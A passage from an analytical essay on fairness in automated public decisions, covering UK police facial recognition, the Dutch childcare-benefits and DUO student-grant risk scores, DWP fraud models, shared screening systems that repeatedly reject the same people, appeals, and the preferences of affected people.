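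In December 2025 the Home Office planned to start operational tests early in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) now says forces can adopt the algorithm from 2027 and calls it "without bias". The test supports only the narrower claim that the algorithm showed no bias on clear photographs at suitable thresholds. The laboratory warns that picture quality changes the scores, so police may need a different threshold for poor images.

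The same announcement promises independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, a legal code of practice, and a watchdog that can ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Testing alone would not have prevented the events of 2024, because the police already had the results when they chose the lower threshold. The watchdog could help if it has a say over such settings and learns of test results promptly. The ICO, the existing data regulator, wrote in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

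### Benefits and student grants

A wrong fraud finding can do more harm than the questioning that usually follows a wrong match, because it can take away a family's income. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, many of them from ethnic minorities. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, often had to repay the whole benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes, and the authorities took some families' children into care.

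The model increased checks on foreign parents, and the repayment rule made each error ruinous. A model with equal error rates would have spread the damage more evenly without reducing it much. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000, but many waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

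Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to decide whose address to check, sometimes by visiting. The score depended on the type of education, the student's age and the distance from the parents' home. It did not include ethnicity, but students with a migration background more often attended vocational colleges and lived near their parents, so DUO checked them more often. The education minister apologised in 2024, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. DUO could have found the problem much earlier by comparing the groups it selected with the groups that received the grant.

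Britain's Department for Work and Pensions compared outcomes between groups for a model that looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Guardian published the results in December 2024, after the campaign group Public Law Project obtained them under freedom-of-information law. The department found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It saw no immediate concern about discrimination because a member of staff makes the final decision. The analysis did not cover race or sex, and the department withheld which groups the model selected more often.

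The size of the total burden can be as important as the gap. Earlier that year, the Guardian had reported that about two-thirds of the housing benefit claims flagged as high risk by another of the department's systems were legitimate. Over three years, more than 200,000 people had faced an unnecessary investigation. This total does not show whether some groups were affected more than others, but everyone wrongly investigated had to prove that their claim was correct.

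### When every organisation rejects the same person

A job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another. If both employers use the same screening system, the second application may fail for the same reason. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants from group A and 30 per cent from group B, and everyone applies to all five:

| Qualified applicants rejected by all five, per 10,000 | Group A | Group B |
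|---|---|---|
| Five systems with unrelated errors | 3 | 24 |
| One shared system | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The number of wrongful rejections is the same in both rows, and so are all the group metrics for each employer. But with a shared system, the errors fall repeatedly on the same people, who get no interviews. An audit of one employer cannot detect this.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (*Picking on the Same Person*, 2022) measure the effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were unrelated. In the table, the result for group A would be 2,000 divided by 3.2, or 625. In their experiments on standard fairness datasets, models that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Building models on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects,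 depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines commercial systems across 11 datasets of text, images and speech. Some people received a wrong result from every available product, and this happened more often than it would if the products' errors were independent. When a product improved, most of the benefit went to people another product already served correctly.

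These tests covered tasks such as recognising speech and emotion, not hiring. Some cases are also hard enough that independent systems would fail on them too. The pymetrics study described earlier shows that one supplier can screen applicants for 156 employers. But a shared supplier need not produce identical decisions, because it can train a different model for each job. A shared system may also be more accurate than the ones it replaces, which would reduce total errors while concentrating those that remain.

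### Human review and appeals

In the Dutch childcare case, a civil servant reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores. *Xenophobic Machines* reports that the reviewer was not told why a score was high. A reviewer in this position can only look for something suspicious, and may find a minor mistake in almost any file. Parents could appeal, but an appeal does little for people harmed by a rule itself rather than by an official's misapplication of it. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court upheld the rule that a parent with an incomplete claim had to repay everything. The court later acknowledged that it had held to this interpretation for too long.

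Few people appeal, even when they are likely to win. KFF, a health-policy organisation, examined requests to private Medicare insurers for advance approval of treatment. Patients and doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of refusals in 2023, and the insurers reversed about 82 per cent of the decisions appealed. These figures cover decisions by staff as well as by software. Out of every 100 refusals, about 12 were appealed and 10 were reversed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 88 should be lower. But if only a quarter of those 88 refusals were wrong, 22 errors would remain, more than twice the number corrected.

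Unequal access to appeals also changes who bears the errors. If 30 per cent of the wrongly flagged people in group A had their flags cancelled on appeal before any harm was done, but only 10 per cent in group B did, the remaining errors would fall from 120 to 84 in A and from 160 to 144 in B. The gap between the groups would grow from 40 people to 60 with no change to the model.

People also need to know about a decision to appeal it. A person whose custody photograph appears in a police search is not told, and a rejected job applicant seldom learns which tool made the recommendation. Random checks by the organisation, like those Amsterdam planned after its pilot, could find errors that no one can contest.

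### What affected people want

Governments often justify automation by its speed. In *Heterogeneous Preferences and Asymmetric Insights for AI Use Among Welfare Claimants and Non-claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked more than 3,000 people in the United States and Britain to choose between slower benefit decisions by staff and faster ones by AI that made more mistakes. People in general accepted a modest loss of accuracy in return for speed, but claimants were less willing to do so. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when paid for accurate guesses. An agency that relies on a survey of the whole population may therefore choose a system that the people subject to it would reject.

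Asking people to choose the metric is harder, because they first have to understand the options. In *"I Think This Is Fair"*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people without AI expertise to act as potential applicants in a credit-scoring scenario and choose which characteristics to protect, which metrics to use and how large a gap to allow. Participants wanted to protect characteristics well beyond those in discrimination law, adapted the metrics to the context, and generally set stricter limits than experts usually do. Some wanted to design their own definition of fairness. They also disagreed with one another, so consulting them would not by itself have given the lender a single standard. None of them stood to lose a real loan, and people may choose differently when a stricter limit would affect their own application.

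To prepare its new law on face recognition, the British government drew on a representative survey of 3,920 adults, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). It also held separate discussions with under-represented groups. If the results for benefit claimants apply to policing, those discussions are a better guide than the survey to where people at risk of a wrong match would set the threshold.
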